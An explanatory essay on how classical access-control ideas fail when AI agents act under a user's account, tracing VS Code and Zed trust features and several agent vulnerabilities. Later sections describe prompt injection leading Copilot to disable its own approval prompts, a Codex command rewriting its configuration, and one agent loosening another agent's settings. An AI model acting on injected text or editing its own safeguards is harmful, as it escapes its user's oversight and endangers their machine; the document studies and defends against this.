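# How software permission and trust models change when automated agents act in place of users

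## How software decides who is allowed to act

Access control is the part of computer security that determines which people and programs may read, change or run which things on a computer. Operating systems, browsers, databases and online services all have some form of it. When a text editor saves a file, it sends a request to the operating system. The operating system checks whether the request is permitted, usually without the user noticing, and then carries it out or refuses it.

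The basic design dates from the 1960s and early 1970s, when many people began to share a single machine. Its original purpose, as Lampson (1971) explained in *Protection*, was to keep one user's malice or error from harming other users. Systems descended from it do this well, but they are much weaker at protecting users from the programs they run themselves. For a long time, that weakness mattered mainly when a program was malicious or badly broken. It matters far more with AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to choose and carry out actions, such as editing files or running commands, towards a goal a person has set. An agent commonly runs under that person's own account.

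### Subjects, objects and the access matrix

In access control, a *subject* is whatever makes a request, in practice a running program. An *object* is what the request is for, such as a file, a device, or another program. A *permission* allows one form of access, so permission to read a file is separate from permission to change it. The *principal* is the person or program whose authority the system checks when deciding whether to allow a request. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines the principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and therefore as the unit of accountability.

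*Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) phrases the classical question as "May this subject perform this operation on this object", under whatever conditions apply. The question can be written as a triple (s, o, r) of the subject, the object, and the right that the subject wants to exercise.

Lampson's paper supplied the standard way to picture permissions, a table *A* called the access matrix. It has a row for every subject (his word was "domain") and a column for every object, and each cell lists the rights that the subject has over the object. The system grants a request (s, o, r), by subject s to use right r on object o, exactly when r is in the cell A[s, o]. Real systems do not store the matrix as one big table, since most cells would be empty. Many store it by column, attaching to each file an access control list of who may do what to it.

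Suppose Ana and Ben have accounts on the same machine. The machine stores Ana's report, a file of passwords for her online services, and a file of machine-wide settings that only an administrator may change.

| | report | passwords | machine settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | read, write | read, write | read |
| **Ben** | read | none | read |

When Ana opens a text editor, the operating system runs it under her account and attaches her identity to every request it makes. The editor has no row of its own in the access matrix, and it cannot change the identity attached to its requests. In Lampson's example, process 6389 sends the message 31, 45, 9, and the receiver gets 6389, 31, 45, 9. The sender cannot change the first number because the system adds it. When the editor tries to save the report, the system checks (Ana, report, write) and finds that Ana has that right. An attempt to save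 over the machine settings fails because she has no right to change them.

Now let an agent run inside the editor, under the same account, and let Ana ask it to shorten her report.

| What happens | Triple the system checks | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ana edits the report and saves it | (Ana, report, write) | yes |
| The agent edits the report and saves it | (Ana, report, write) | yes |
| Ana looks up a password | (Ana, passwords, read) | yes |
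| The agent opens the password file, which the task did not call for | (Ana, passwords, read) | yes |
| The agent tries to change the machine settings | (Ana, machine settings, write) | no |

The system is working correctly, since the identity label is genuine and the matrix is set as the administrator wanted. The answers match because the inputs match. The subject in every row is Ana, and the triple doesn't record whether she or a program working for her is acting.

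Under Lampson's rules, a subject with "owner" access to an object can also change the matrix by adding rights to that object for other subjects. Because Ana owns her password file, an agent running as Ana could give Ben permission to read it, and the system would treat that as Ana's decision.

In theory, an agent could have a row of its own. In *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), Miller, Yee and Shapiro point out that Lampson's definition allows very fine-grained subjects, down to single processes. They explain that systems built on access control lists instead group all of a person's processes under the user account, because each list has to name its subjects and someone has to keep those names current. That is manageable for a few dozen people but not for processes that start and stop all day. In 2003 they knew of no access-list system that treated individual processes as separate subjects,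 although administrators sometimes created special accounts for particular programs. Phones have since moved some way in that direction. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, gives the example of Android, which stops one third-party app from directly reading another's parts of the file system.

Saltzer and Schroeder suggested that one person might use more than one principal. A user responsible for valuable data could do unrelated work while logged in as a principal with no access to that data, purely to prevent accidents.

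### Ambient authority, least privilege and complete mediation

The editor in the example only had to name the password file and the operation. It never had to show why it should have the file, because its permission came from the account it ran under. Security researchers call permission that a program gets automatically from its account *ambient authority*. The main alternative is a *capability*, which Saltzer and Schroeder describe as an unforgeable ticket that entitles its holder to one named object. A program that holds only a ticket for the report cannot open the password file, whichever account it runs under.

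Ambient authority is convenient, and it makes every program a matter of trust. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed this as the problem of the borrowed program. If a user runs somebody else's program in the ordinary way, that program can exercise every permission the user has, so the user needs a certain amount of faith in whoever wrote it. A Trojan horse is a program that abuses this faith, doing something useful in the open and something else out of sight. (Workspace Trust, the feature of the code editor Visual Studio Code that asks whether the user trusts a folder's authors, is a recent attempt to put the question of faith to the user directly.)

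"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" (1975) lists eight design principles, two of which are relevant here. *Least privilege* means that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Primarily, this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also shortens the investigation afterwards, because fewer programs could have caused the harm. *Complete mediation* means that the system must check every access to every object. According to the paper, this requires a foolproof method of identifying the source of each request. The paper also advises designers to be suspicious of any scheme that saves time by remembering an earlier answer, since the permission may have changed.

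Ana's machine satisfies complete mediation, because the system checked all five requests in the second table. But it fails least privilege badly, because an agent asked to shorten a report could use her passwords. The two principles are easy to confuse. A vendor who truthfully says that every action passes a permission check has shown only that the system satisfies complete mediation. The operating system reliably identifies the "source of each request", but only as an account.

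Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to an ordinary program. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* contrasts agents with phone apps. An app generally does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs and the user can review the list at installation. An agent gets its task in a sentence of ordinary language, and the task may change along the way, so nobody can list the permissions in advance. Newer proposals would tie an agent's authority to the task instead of the account, but someone would still have to work out which permissions the user's request implies.

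### The confused deputy

A program that isn't malicious can still do harm with legitimate permissions. The standard example is Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a short account he describes as "nearly true" of Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers in the 1970s.

Tymshare offered its customers a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. Customers could name a file where the compiler would write optional debugging output. The company also wanted statistics on how people used the programming language, so its engineers gave the compiler permission to write files in the compiler's home directory, which held both the statistics file and the company's billing records. A customer who had learned the name of the billing file named it as the file for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission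 to write in that directory, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The customer had no permission to write to the billing file. The compiler had that permission for a different purpose and used it on the customer's behalf. Hardy called such a program a *confused deputy*. He traced the confusion to the program having authority from both the customer who ran it and the company that licensed it, with no way to indicate which authority a given request relied on. *Confused Deputy*, a University of Texas lecture on the case, attributes the problem to too much ambient authority. The system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write to the billing file, and it was.

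Most of Hardy's article explains why the obvious repairs fail. The compiler could refuse any file name in its home directory, but some users had legitimate reasons to write there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but other files were sensitive too, and someone would have to revise the compiler whenever another appeared. The code for writing debugging output was correct when its author wrote it, but became wrong when somebody else later granted the licence. Tymshare's engineers added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, then found that some applications needed more than two.

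Hardy preferred to solve this with capabilities. The customer would hand over a ticket for the output file instead of its name, and the ticket would both identify the file and carry permission to write to it. A customer without a ticket for the billing file could not ask for it. Hardy worked for Key Logic, a company whose operating system used capabilities throughout, so he was not a neutral judge of the remedy, but his diagnosis has held up. Miller and colleagues later named the property Hardy wanted "no designation without authority" and argued that no system based on access control lists can have it.

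### The trusted path

A system should accept some actions, such as typing a password or granting a new permission, only from a person. For these, designers have long used a *trusted path*. The *Glossary* of the Orange Book, the US Defense Department's 1985 criteria for evaluating secure computers, defines it as a mechanism that lets a person at a terminal communicate directly with the trusted computing base, the hardware and software that enforce the security policy. Only the person or the trusted computing base can activate it, and untrusted software cannot imitate it. The current *trusted path* entry from NIST, the US standards agency, has nearly the same wording.

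One way to build a trusted path is to reserve a key. *A trusted path mechanism for an operating system* (1989), listed in the Global Patent Index, describes a "Secure Attention" key that opens a protected line between the keyboard and the operating system. Other programs can neither listen in on that line nor forge it. The mechanism must ensure both that a person pressed the key and that the box asking that person for a password belongs to the system. The design-pattern entry *Trusted Path* (2016) records the general rule Ka-Ping Yee stated in 2002, that the interface must give the user an "unspoofable and faithful" channel to anything that manipulates permissions on the user's behalf.

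An ordinary mouse click provides much less assurance than a trusted path. It reaches a program as a message that a click took place at certain coordinates, and on many systems other software can produce the same message. Even a trusted path establishes only that a person was there and pressed something. The person may have misread the question. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes this among the weaknesses a security design has to allow for.

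### How text becomes an action

The AI model inside an agent produces only text. To act, it writes a structured request, a *tool call*, that names a tool (read a file, run a command, send a message) and gives its inputs. Conventional software around the model receives the tool call, carries it out, and adds the result to the text that the model processes next. The model then produces another tool call or a final reply. A long task may involve hundreds of these rounds. The operating system checks permissions only when the surrounding software tries to access a file or the network.

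Many tools come from outside the agent. An *MCP server* is a program that offers tools or data to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for such connections. Wei and Xiong collected counts showing about 50 public servers when the protocol launched in November 2024 and 22,408 entries in one registry in August 2026. Registry listings overstate how many servers are running. A separate measurement in 2026 reached 7,973 live remote servers and found that 40.55% of them exposed tools without authentication, meaning they did not check who was making a request.

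The results of tool calls can cause trouble because they may contain text that reads like instructions. *Prompt injection* is text in a file, web page or tool result that an AI model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. David C gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. A recruiter uses a model to screen CVs, and an applicant hides a line in one of them telling the model to approve it.

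His title refers to SQL injection, an older and similar-looking flaw in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers now know how to stop this, because a database handles commands and data differently, and a properly written query keeps whatever the visitor typed as data. A language model has no such separation. It receives the user's request, the developer's rules and the contents of the web page as one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text), and processes them all the same way, by predicting what comes next. Developers can put markers around the untrusted part, or train the model to give it less weight. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a September 2026 review, concludes that these measures reduce the risk without removing it, and that the studies behind them differ too much in agents, attacks and definitions of success to establish a general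 solution.

Researchers still debate how permanent the problem is. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that depend on the model. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026), which reports experiments on models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, argues that even a clean separation of instructions from data would not be enough for capable agents, because a useful agent has to act on things it reads. If Ana asks an agent to get a downloaded project working, it has to follow the setup steps in the project's own files. A fixed rule against some action will block legitimate work, and a rule permitting it will let through an attacker who supplies a plausible context.

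On Ana's machine, this recreates the problem with Hardy's compiler. A stranger who cannot read her password file writes a sentence into a document, the agent reads the document and requests the file, and the system approves the request because it checks (Ana, passwords, read). But Tymshare's compiler had separate code for the statistics and for the customer's output, so its programmers knew which authority each should use and lacked only a way to tell the operating system. With an agent, the stranger's text and Ana's instructions mix inside the model. Capabilities would reduce what an agent could be tricked into doing, but an agent that properly holds capabilities for both Ana's passwords and her email could still be tricked into emailing the passwords. David C calls models "inherently confusable" for this reason, and advises designers to limit what a deceived model can do.

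### What a click used to show

When a user clicks Save, the click indicates who is acting, what they intend, and that they accept the consequence. It isn't proof, since a colleague might be sitting at the user's desk or the user's hand might have slipped. But the inference is usually right, so designers have had little reason to record identity, intent, and acceptance separately.

The bundling is easy to see in payment systems, because handling money requires deciding who is liable. The specification for the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a proposed standard for purchases by agents, states that today's payment systems assume a human is directly clicking "buy" on a trusted website, and that authentication, authorization and liability all depend on that assumption.

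When an agent acts for a user, an action may be recorded under the user's name even though the user didn't choose it, intend it or accept its consequences. Suppose Ana tells her agent to tidy a project folder and it deletes drafts she wanted to keep. The computer's records name Ana, although the agent chose the deletion. She intended only to tidy the folder, and it is doubtful that she accepted the loss of the drafts, since she never saw the request to delete them. If the agent was following a sentence that a stranger had planted in one of the files, the intention to delete was the stranger's, but the access check would still have returned the same answer. AP2's developers ask who should answer for a purchase that goes wrong in this way. Their candidates are the user who delegated the task, the developer of the agent, the merchant who took the order and the network that processed the payment.

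## How code editors came to ask whether a folder is trusted

Programmers often download projects from colleagues, employers and strangers and open them in a code editor, a text editor with added tools for building, testing and checking programs. Until 2021, Microsoft's Visual Studio Code had no general way to treat a stranger's project differently from the user's own. Opening a folder let its contents draw on the user's permissions, unless an individual feature showed a warning first.

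### Why opening a project can run code

In most software, opening a folder only displays its files. Visual Studio Code treats a folder as a project and searches it for information on how to build, check and run that project.

Suppose Ana downloads a stranger's project and opens it. The project may define *tasks*, commands for jobs such as building the program. It may come with its own copy of a *linter*, a tool that checks code for mistakes and breaches of a team's style. Building the project or installing the packages it depends on runs scripts that its authors supplied. Debugging starts the program itself. *Extensions*, add-ons mostly written by outside developers, may do several of these things in the background while Ana reads the code.

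Chris Dias of the Visual Studio Code team described these routes in *Workspace Trust* (2021), which introduced the new feature. Some are hard to spot. A build step that runs before debugging can include an extra command unrelated to the build, and a small edit can make the editor load the project's linter instead of the one the user installed. In every case, he wrote, the tools are working as designed. Builds run automatically because programmers find that convenient, and editors load a project's linter so that everyone on the team follows the same style rules.

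Visual Studio Code keeps a project's settings and tasks in a subfolder of the project, and teams store that subfolder in the shared repository along with the code. Anyone who clones the repository (downloads a full copy) gets the settings too. According to Visual Studio Code's current documentation, *Workspace Trust*, some of these settings contain the location of a program for the editor to start. Whoever writes such a setting chooses a program that will run on other people's machines.

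The program then runs with the ambient authority of Ana's account. Saltzer and Schroeder worried about borrowed programs like this in 1975, but in this case Ana may not know she has borrowed one.

### From many warnings to one question

The Visual Studio Code team first added a warning wherever somebody found a risk. The extension for Jupyter notebooks, documents that mix text with runnable code, warned users that opening certain visualizations could run scripts embedded in the notebook. The extension for the programming language Go ignored some settings from untrusted folders and offered a button to trust the folder. ESLint, a popular tool for checking JavaScript code, posed a more serious risk because it ran as soon as the folder loaded. Its warning became the editor's first modal dialog for this purpose, a box that blocks everything else until the user answers.

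Users had to answer several slightly different questions about the same folder, and no answer covered the whole folder. The developers had to add another prompt each time someone reported another route. Dias called this a losing battle. The developers decided to build one trust decision into the editor and let extensions check it.

The first design was meant to avoid interrupting the user. A folder would open in Restricted Mode, which turned off the features that could run its code, and the user could grant trust at any time. A mark on the settings icon, and later a new security icon, showed that the folder was untrusted. A notification asking whether to trust the folder would appear only when the editor or an extension needed to run something.

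People in the tests ignored the notification and overlooked the icons, and usage data showed that very few granted trust through them. In user studies, participants saw features missing, assumed they had broken something, and spent their time trying to fix it. Dias gives no figures for either result, but the second problem is worse than inattention because these users didn't know a security feature was responsible and so had no reason to look for a trust decision.

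The team therefore moved the question to when the user opened a folder. Version 1.57, released in 2021, showed a modal dialog asking whether the user trusted the people who wrote the files in the folder. Answering yes enabled all features, while answering no opened the folder in Restricted Mode.

Many users disliked the dialog, which appeared for every new folder. The team had tried to make it appear less often by adding a checkbox that trusted the parent folder and everything beneath it. Interviews had suggested that developers usually keep their work in one main folder and consider it safe. Dias did this himself, keeping code from Microsoft's repositories in one folder and everything else in a "scratch" folder. He had also turned off the startup dialog, so anything in the scratch folder opened in restricted mode without a prompt. Some colleagues also hid the warning banner, which he thought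 went too far.

Trusting a parent folder makes the dialog bearable, but the user is then judging where code is saved rather than who wrote it. As How-To Geek pointed out in its guide, trusting a top-level projects folder means trusting every repository inside it, which undermines the protection. If Ana saves a stranger's project in that folder, it gets the trust she meant for her own work.

The editor's single trust question did not replace all the others. According to *Visual Studio Code workspace trust*, by the security company Snyk, its scanning extension asks for folder trust separately from the editor because a scan may start package managers that run code from the project.

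### What Restricted Mode switches off

Restricted Mode still lets a person read and edit text. It limits the features through which the folder could cause something to run.

| Feature | How the folder could use it | What happens in Restricted Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The folder defines the commands | The editor asks for trust before running or even listing them |
| Debugging | Starting a debug session can run programs | The editor asks for trust first |
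| Terminal | The command line may run files it finds in the folder | It stays closed by default |
| Folder settings | A setting can point to a program | The editor ignores the risky settings |
| Extensions | They may run the folder's code or obey its settings | They stay off unless their authors have declared support |
| AI agents | They may follow instructions hidden in files | They do not run |

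Visual Studio Code's *Workspace Trust Extension Guide* asks extension authors to consider whether their extension treats anything in the folder as code, or takes settings from the folder that affect what it executes. They can then declare full, limited or no support for Restricted Mode. With limited support, the author lists the sensitive settings, and the editor uses the user's own values for those instead of the folder's. An extension with no declaration stays disabled if it contains code. Extensions without code, such as colour themes, work as usual. Users can override an author's declaration.

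This is a sensible default, but the documentation warns that a malicious extension can still run code and ignore Restricted Mode. Dias made the same point in 2021 when he described Workspace Trust as a way of helping good extensions make good decisions. The protection comes entirely from the editor and its extensions not starting certain things. The operating system plays no part, and Ana's account has the same permissions in a restricted folder as in a trusted one.

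### What the design assumes about the user

The dialog asks about authors because the editor cannot tell whether code is malicious or where it came from. Dias reasoned that the user does know where it came from. The code might come from the user, an employer, a friend, or a stranger on the internet, and a sensible person would answer differently in each case.

This works well for the folders at either end of that range. It works less well for a project with hundreds of contributors, or for one whose dependencies come from people the user has never heard of. A user can also know where a folder came from without knowing who wrote it, as Ana might if a recruiter with a convincing company name sent her a repository.

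The design also assumes that one answer is enough. Dias promised that once a user trusted a folder, the editor would not bother them again. Visual Studio Code adds the folder's location to a list of trusted places, and the trust lasts until someone removes it. The extension guide describes this as the user having "explicitly trusted the contents of the workspace", but the list records only the location, and the contents can change. If Ana trusts a project on Monday and downloads its latest changes on Friday, the editor treats the new code as trusted without asking her again.

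Visual Studio Code prompts the user again when they open a file from outside the trusted folder or add another folder to a trusted workspace. In both cases, the user is bringing in something new from elsewhere. The editor does not prompt when a file already inside the folder changes, which makes sense if the user made the change or at least chose to bring it in. Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to be suspicious of remembered permissions applies here, and it applies more strongly once an agent can rewrite files in a folder that its user trusted earlier.

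The assumptions behind the 2021 design were still reasonable approximations. Asking after every change would have brought back the stream of prompts the team was trying to end, and programmers made most of the changes in their folders themselves. Anyone who wanted to exploit the assumptions also had to persuade someone to say yes to the prompt.

### The dispute of early 2026

In July 2021, Dias wrote that there had not yet been an exploit through Visual Studio Code. By January 2026, attackers were using the editor in a campaign known as Contagious Interview, which researchers had attributed to a group working for North Korea. *Threat Actors Expand Abuse of Microsoft Visual Studio Code* (Xhaflaire, 2026) described attacks from the campaign that Jamf, which sells security software for Apple devices, had been following. The victims were developers, often people who believed they were applying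 for a job and had received a repository as a technical test.

When a victim opened the repository, the editor showed its trust dialog. If the victim granted trust, a task in the project ran automatically and led to the installation of a backdoor that let the attackers run further code on the machine. GitHub removed the repository that Jamf reported. Xhaflaire advised developers to review a repository's contents before marking it as trusted.

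The report set off a long argument on the discussion site Hacker News, which Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo-Based Attacks* recounts. The team member, Daniel Imms, argued that Workspace Trust was the protection against this kind of attack, and that the attackers got around it by relying on victims to click through the warning and grant trust. A development tool has to execute code from the project to offer completion, testing or debugging, so turning off automatic tasks would not save someone who had trusted a malicious folder. Anyone unsure could choose Restricted Mode. At a certain point, he wrote, "it's really on the user" not to dismiss a large warning and claim to trust things they don't.

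His critics mostly accepted that the dialog appeared, but complained that it told people too little for their answer to be meaningful. One had used the editor for years without knowing exactly what Restricted Mode was. Another thought the statement that the editor "may automatically execute files" read like boilerplate. Some commenters knew that running a project's tests would run its code, but hadn't realised that trusting the folder could be enough to run it. Others said that people who see the same dialog for every folder learn to click through it.

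Imms defended the word "may" as accurate because the core editor cannot determine what trusting a folder will trigger, which depends on the installed extensions. For the same reason, he resisted a suggestion to show a special warning when a folder contains tasks, since tasks are only one of many things that trusting a folder can trigger. The team had considered adding more detail to the dialog but decided it would be too much to read.

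He was right about the mechanism, since by Xhaflaire's own account the code runs only after the victim grants trust. But it is hard to treat that click as an informed decision when the editor could not have shown the victim what it would permit. The critics had only their own experience, not measurements, of how often people click through. Their view is consistent with the 2021 user studies, in which participants did not understand Restricted Mode even when they were in it. A job applicant also has an unusually strong reason to grant trust, because the test usually involves getting the project to run.

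### Which changes shipped

Visual Studio Code turned automatic tasks off by default in version 1.109, as Imms had said it would during the argument. According to the release notes of 4 February 2026, *January 2026 (version 1.109)*, the change was meant to prevent unintended execution when someone opens a folder. Trusting a folder no longer starts its tasks unless the user has chosen that behaviour. Extensions and other features can still run the folder's code, as Imms had cautioned.

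He also opened a request to revise the dialog's wording. The button for declining trust had offered to "browse" the folder in Restricted Mode, which suggested that users couldn't edit files there. By 26 January, a test build of 1.109 used "open" instead. In another request, he asked for temporary and system folders to open in Restricted Mode without a trust prompt.

He was much more doubtful about opening every new folder in Restricted Mode, as some commenters wanted. He wrote that this would add to the confusion and be a big change to the user experience, and he doubted it would ever happen. But version 1.126 of Visual Studio Code (2026), released five months later on 24 June, opens new folders in Restricted Mode and shows a banner in place of the dialog. This also met his request about temporary folders, since the editor no longer asks at opening by default. The same release removed a button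 that trusted the parent folder, because it looked just like the ordinary trust button beside it and people could easily trust more than they intended. Users can still trust a parent folder by adding it to the list themselves.

The new default is close to the design that failed in testing before the 2021 release. One difference is that it shows a banner across the top of the window, where the early versions had small icons. Many users have also had five years to learn what a trust decision is. According to the release notes, the default changed because the dialog interrupted people before they could look at the folder's contents. The notes report no new user studies, so it is unclear whether people now understand why features are missing.

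After the change, a reflexive click is no longer enough to run a stranger's code on the computer of a job applicant like the victims Jamf described, and the applicant can read the files first. The change helps less if the applicant reads them, notices nothing wrong, and still has to run the project to finish the test.

### Zed's version

Zed, a newer code editor, adopted a similar default six months earlier. *Zed Moves Toward Secure-by-Default* (Swanson, 2025) announced the change on 17 December 2025, after Aaron Portnoy of the security company Mindgard reported two vulnerabilities. Previously, opening a project was enough to let Zed act on the project's settings. Those settings could make Zed start MCP servers, which supply tools to agents, or *language servers*, background programs that provide features such as code completion. A malicious project could therefore run any code with the user's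 privileges, and one of the two vulnerabilities allowed this as soon as the user opened the project.

Zed responded by opening every new *worktree*, its term for any folder or single file opened as a project, in its own Restricted Mode. The announcement listed project settings and the two kinds of server as restricted, and Zed's current documentation adds project tasks, debugging configurations and commands that run automatically. Tools that Zed has installed for the whole editor still start, whether or not the folder is trusted.

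Swanson's reasoning differs from the position Imms took a month later. Under what Swanson calls secure-by-default design, the manufacturer is initially responsible for security, and users must deliberately choose to accept more risk. This changes what happens when the user does nothing. Zed still lets the user decide whether to trust a particular project, and it offers a setting that trusts everything, which Swanson recommends against for most people.

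Zed also applies trust more narrowly than Visual Studio Code. It records trust separately for each remote connection, so a decision about a local project does not apply to the same path on a server, and logging in to that server as a different user requires a new decision. Otherwise, as in Visual Studio Code, trust survives a restart, and a user can extend it to every folder under a parent, including folders that don't exist yet.

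### Agents in an untrusted folder

Microsoft's team designed Workspace Trust to guard against malicious code, but ordinary text can also mislead an agent. Imms pointed out during the January argument that the only malicious content in a repository might now be a prompt injection in a text document.

According to its documentation, Visual Studio Code does not run agents in an untrusted folder because an agent might take in any file there. This applies in both the main editor and the separate window for managing agents, because the two share one trust decision. The documentation advises people to stay in Restricted Mode until they have reviewed the project for malicious content.

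This cautious rule makes the decision to trust a folder more important. In 2021, trusting a folder allowed its code to run. Now it also allows an agent to read the folder's text and act on it. A reviewer looking for suspicious scripts could easily miss a sentence in a setup guide. Version 1.109 introduced an optional, experimental sandbox that limits the files and websites an agent's commands can reach.

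Ana might also want an agent to read through a stranger's project and explain it before she decides whether to trust it. This is one of the more natural uses of an agent, but the rule prevents it because she has to trust the folder first in Visual Studio Code.

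## What changes when an agent can edit files and settings

If Ana does trust the stranger's folder, her agent can edit its files as well as read them. Most project files hold text or code that has no effect until somebody uses it. But some files in and around the project control the editor's settings, the commands that build the project, or which agent actions need Ana's approval. An agent that can write to those files can change the rules it works under.

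Keeping controls in ordinary files suits programmers, who can read them, copy them to a new computer and share them with colleagues. But the software that reads a control file treats any change to it as one that somebody with the right to make the change wanted. This assumption rarely needed stating before agents arrived.

### How permission to write becomes permission to decide

Two checks may apply when an agent tries to edit a file. The editor decides whether to run the tool call immediately or first show Ana an *approval prompt*, a request to confirm the action. The operating system then checks whether Ana's account is allowed to write to the file.

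The operating system protects its own rules from ordinary programs. But an editor commonly keeps its rules in a file that belongs to Ana, so any program running under her account can normally write to it.

| File the agent edits | Operating system's answer | Who or what uses the file next | What the edit can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's report | yes | Ana | The wording of the report |
| The agent's own settings | yes | The agent's software | Which actions need Ana's approval |
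| A second agent's settings | yes | The second agent's software | What the second agent may do |
| The project's build settings | yes | The editor | Which programs run on Ana's machine |

The answer is the same in every row because the operating system checks only whether Ana may write to the file. It has no information about what other software will do with the contents.

Suppose a file holds the rules that determine which actions need Ana's approval. She may have written the rules to cover every dangerous action she could think of. But if the agent can edit the file without her approval, it can replace her rules with ones that require no approval for anything. Her rules are secure only if they require approval for every action that could change the file.

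In Lampson's access matrix, a subject that can edit the matrix also effectively holds every right it could write into a cell, even if its own row doesn't currently include that right.

Preventing an agent from changing its own approvals is hard in practice, because the agent may be able to write to the rules file with an editing tool, a command, or another program. Even if it cannot change its own approvals, it may still be able to edit other files that control what a second agent or the editor does.

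### The agent's own approvals

GitHub Copilot is an AI programming assistant from GitHub, a code-hosting company that Microsoft owns. In 2025 it gained an agent mode that let the model edit files and run commands. Researchers found that a prompt injection could lead the agent to change the setting that controlled its own approvals and then act without asking the user. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-53773 in the public CVE catalog of known vulnerabilities. Microsoft received a report of it in June 2025 and released a fix in August.

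GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* explains that the developer of each tool in Visual Studio Code can require the user's confirmation before the tool runs. Tools that install extensions always require it. Confirming every tool call would be tedious, so some standard tools, such as the one for reading files, run automatically.

The editing tool had a different safeguard, in which the editor showed the user every change with buttons to keep or undo it. But the agent had already saved the change to disk before the buttons appeared, so the keep button did nothing, and any program watching the file could act on the new contents before the user had looked at them. Visual Studio Code watches its own settings in this way and reloads them as soon as they change.

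This order of events is harmless for Ana's report, because if she dislikes a new paragraph, she can press undo and get the old one back. Undo also restores the text of a control file, but the new setting may already have taken effect. Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*, part of the editor's current documentation, similarly warns that restoring files does not reverse commands that have finished or network requests that have been sent.

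According to GitHub, the agent was designed to save its edits immediately because it makes changes step by step across several files. Reloading settings immediately is convenient for a person who changes a preference and wants to see the result. But the editor required advance approval based on which tool the agent was calling, even though the danger depended on which file the tool would change.

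Several researchers found the flaw at about the same time. The Stack identifies the GitHub researcher as Michael Stepankin, who was testing the problem in late May 2025. GitHub says that outside reports of the same underlying issue arrived around then from Johann Rehberger, who publishes security research as Embrace the Red, and Markus Vervier of Persistent Security. Microsoft's official advisory, *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), credits Rehberger, Vervier and a third researcher, Ari Marzouk. Stepankin considered this attack easier to notice than others he had found because the changed file was visible on screen.

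Microsoft published the advisory on 12 August 2025. It rated the flaw's severity 7.8 out of 10, reported no known attacks and judged exploitation less likely. An attack also required some action by the user. The advisory covers Visual Studio 2022, a larger Microsoft development program separate from Visual Studio Code, and GitHub's article describes the changes to Visual Studio Code.

Visual Studio Code first stopped the agent from editing files outside the open project. Microsoft then added a confirmation step for sensitive files, which reached all users in version 1.104 on 11 September. Microsoft's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025) explains that an agent might accidentally or maliciously change or delete configuration files, with immediate effects on the user's machine. This fix addresses the design error directly, because the editor now checks which file the agent is trying to change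 and requests confirmation before saving the change.

Microsoft had also seen users turn on *auto-approval*, which lets agent actions proceed without a prompt, for every tool at once "without thinking deeply enough about the consequences". Some wrongly believed they had to do this before they could auto-approve terminal commands. In the same release, Microsoft renamed the setting and did not carry over earlier choices, so anyone who wanted it had to turn it on again and face a prominent warning.

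Microsoft presented the reset as a way to correct misunderstandings, but it would also have cancelled any earlier choice that an agent had written into the settings file. A settings file normally records a value but not who chose it, so Microsoft could hardly have reset only the choices that users had not meant to make.

The advisory classed CVE-2025-53773 as *command injection*, a category for programs that pass text on as a command without neutralising its special characters. This category is an odd fit for the error GitHub described, in which the agent made a valid edit to a valid settings file. Three months later, Microsoft described a different flaw in the same family of products as improper validation of AI output, according to STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code* (2025). These labels affect where developers look for similar mistakes. A developer looking for command injection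 would examine how a program assembles its commands, and could easily miss a settings file that the agent is allowed to edit.

### Other ways to reach the same file

A confirmation step in an agent's editing tool covers only changes made with that tool. Most coding agents can also run commands, which can change files without triggering that step.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had a flaw of this kind in 2026. Codex could run commands it classed as safe immediately but needed the user's approval for others, and it wrongly classed some commands as safe. According to OpenAI's description in MITRE's *CVE-2026-19591* (2026), one of these misclassified commands could change Codex's configuration if the file system allowed the write. Codex might later load that configuration and run an attacker's code with the user's privileges. Researchers at Compass Security found the flaw, and OpenAI fixed it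 in later versions.

OpenAI added that the error did not disable the agent's *sandbox*, the limits on file and network access that the operating system enforces on a process. The approval system had to interpret a command to judge it, and it did so incorrectly. On macOS and Linux, the default sandbox could still stop Codex from writing outside the permitted locations, because it only had to check where the command was trying to write.

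This happened about a year after the Copilot fix, at a different company and through a different part of the agent. Both agents had a rule for when to ask for permission, but both could reach the file that set the rule without asking.

### Another agent's settings

Many programmers use more than one agent on the same computer. Ana might use Copilot in her editor and Claude Code in a terminal. Both run under her account, and each keeps its settings in files that her account can change.

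In September 2025 Rehberger showed that a prompt injection could lead one agent to change another's configuration, which he called *cross-agent privilege escalation*. *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* (Willison, 2025) summarises the finding and explains why earlier fixes did not prevent it. Well-designed agents could no longer change their own settings, but that restriction did not cover the settings of another company's agent. Rehberger warned that, with the tools and default settings of the time, a single injection could start a loop in which each agent loosens the restrictions on the next.

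The second agent can't easily detect the problem. It loads and applies its configuration at startup, as it would if Ana had made the change herself. Each vendor can truthfully say that its product enforces its own rules.

Each vendor could keep a list of its competitors' settings files and protect those too. With *n* agents on a machine, each would need protections for the settings of the *n* − 1 others, making *n*(*n* − 1) protections, or two for two agents and twenty for five. The lists would also go out of date whenever a vendor moved a file or a new agent appeared. Hardy rejected a similar repair for his compiler on the same grounds.

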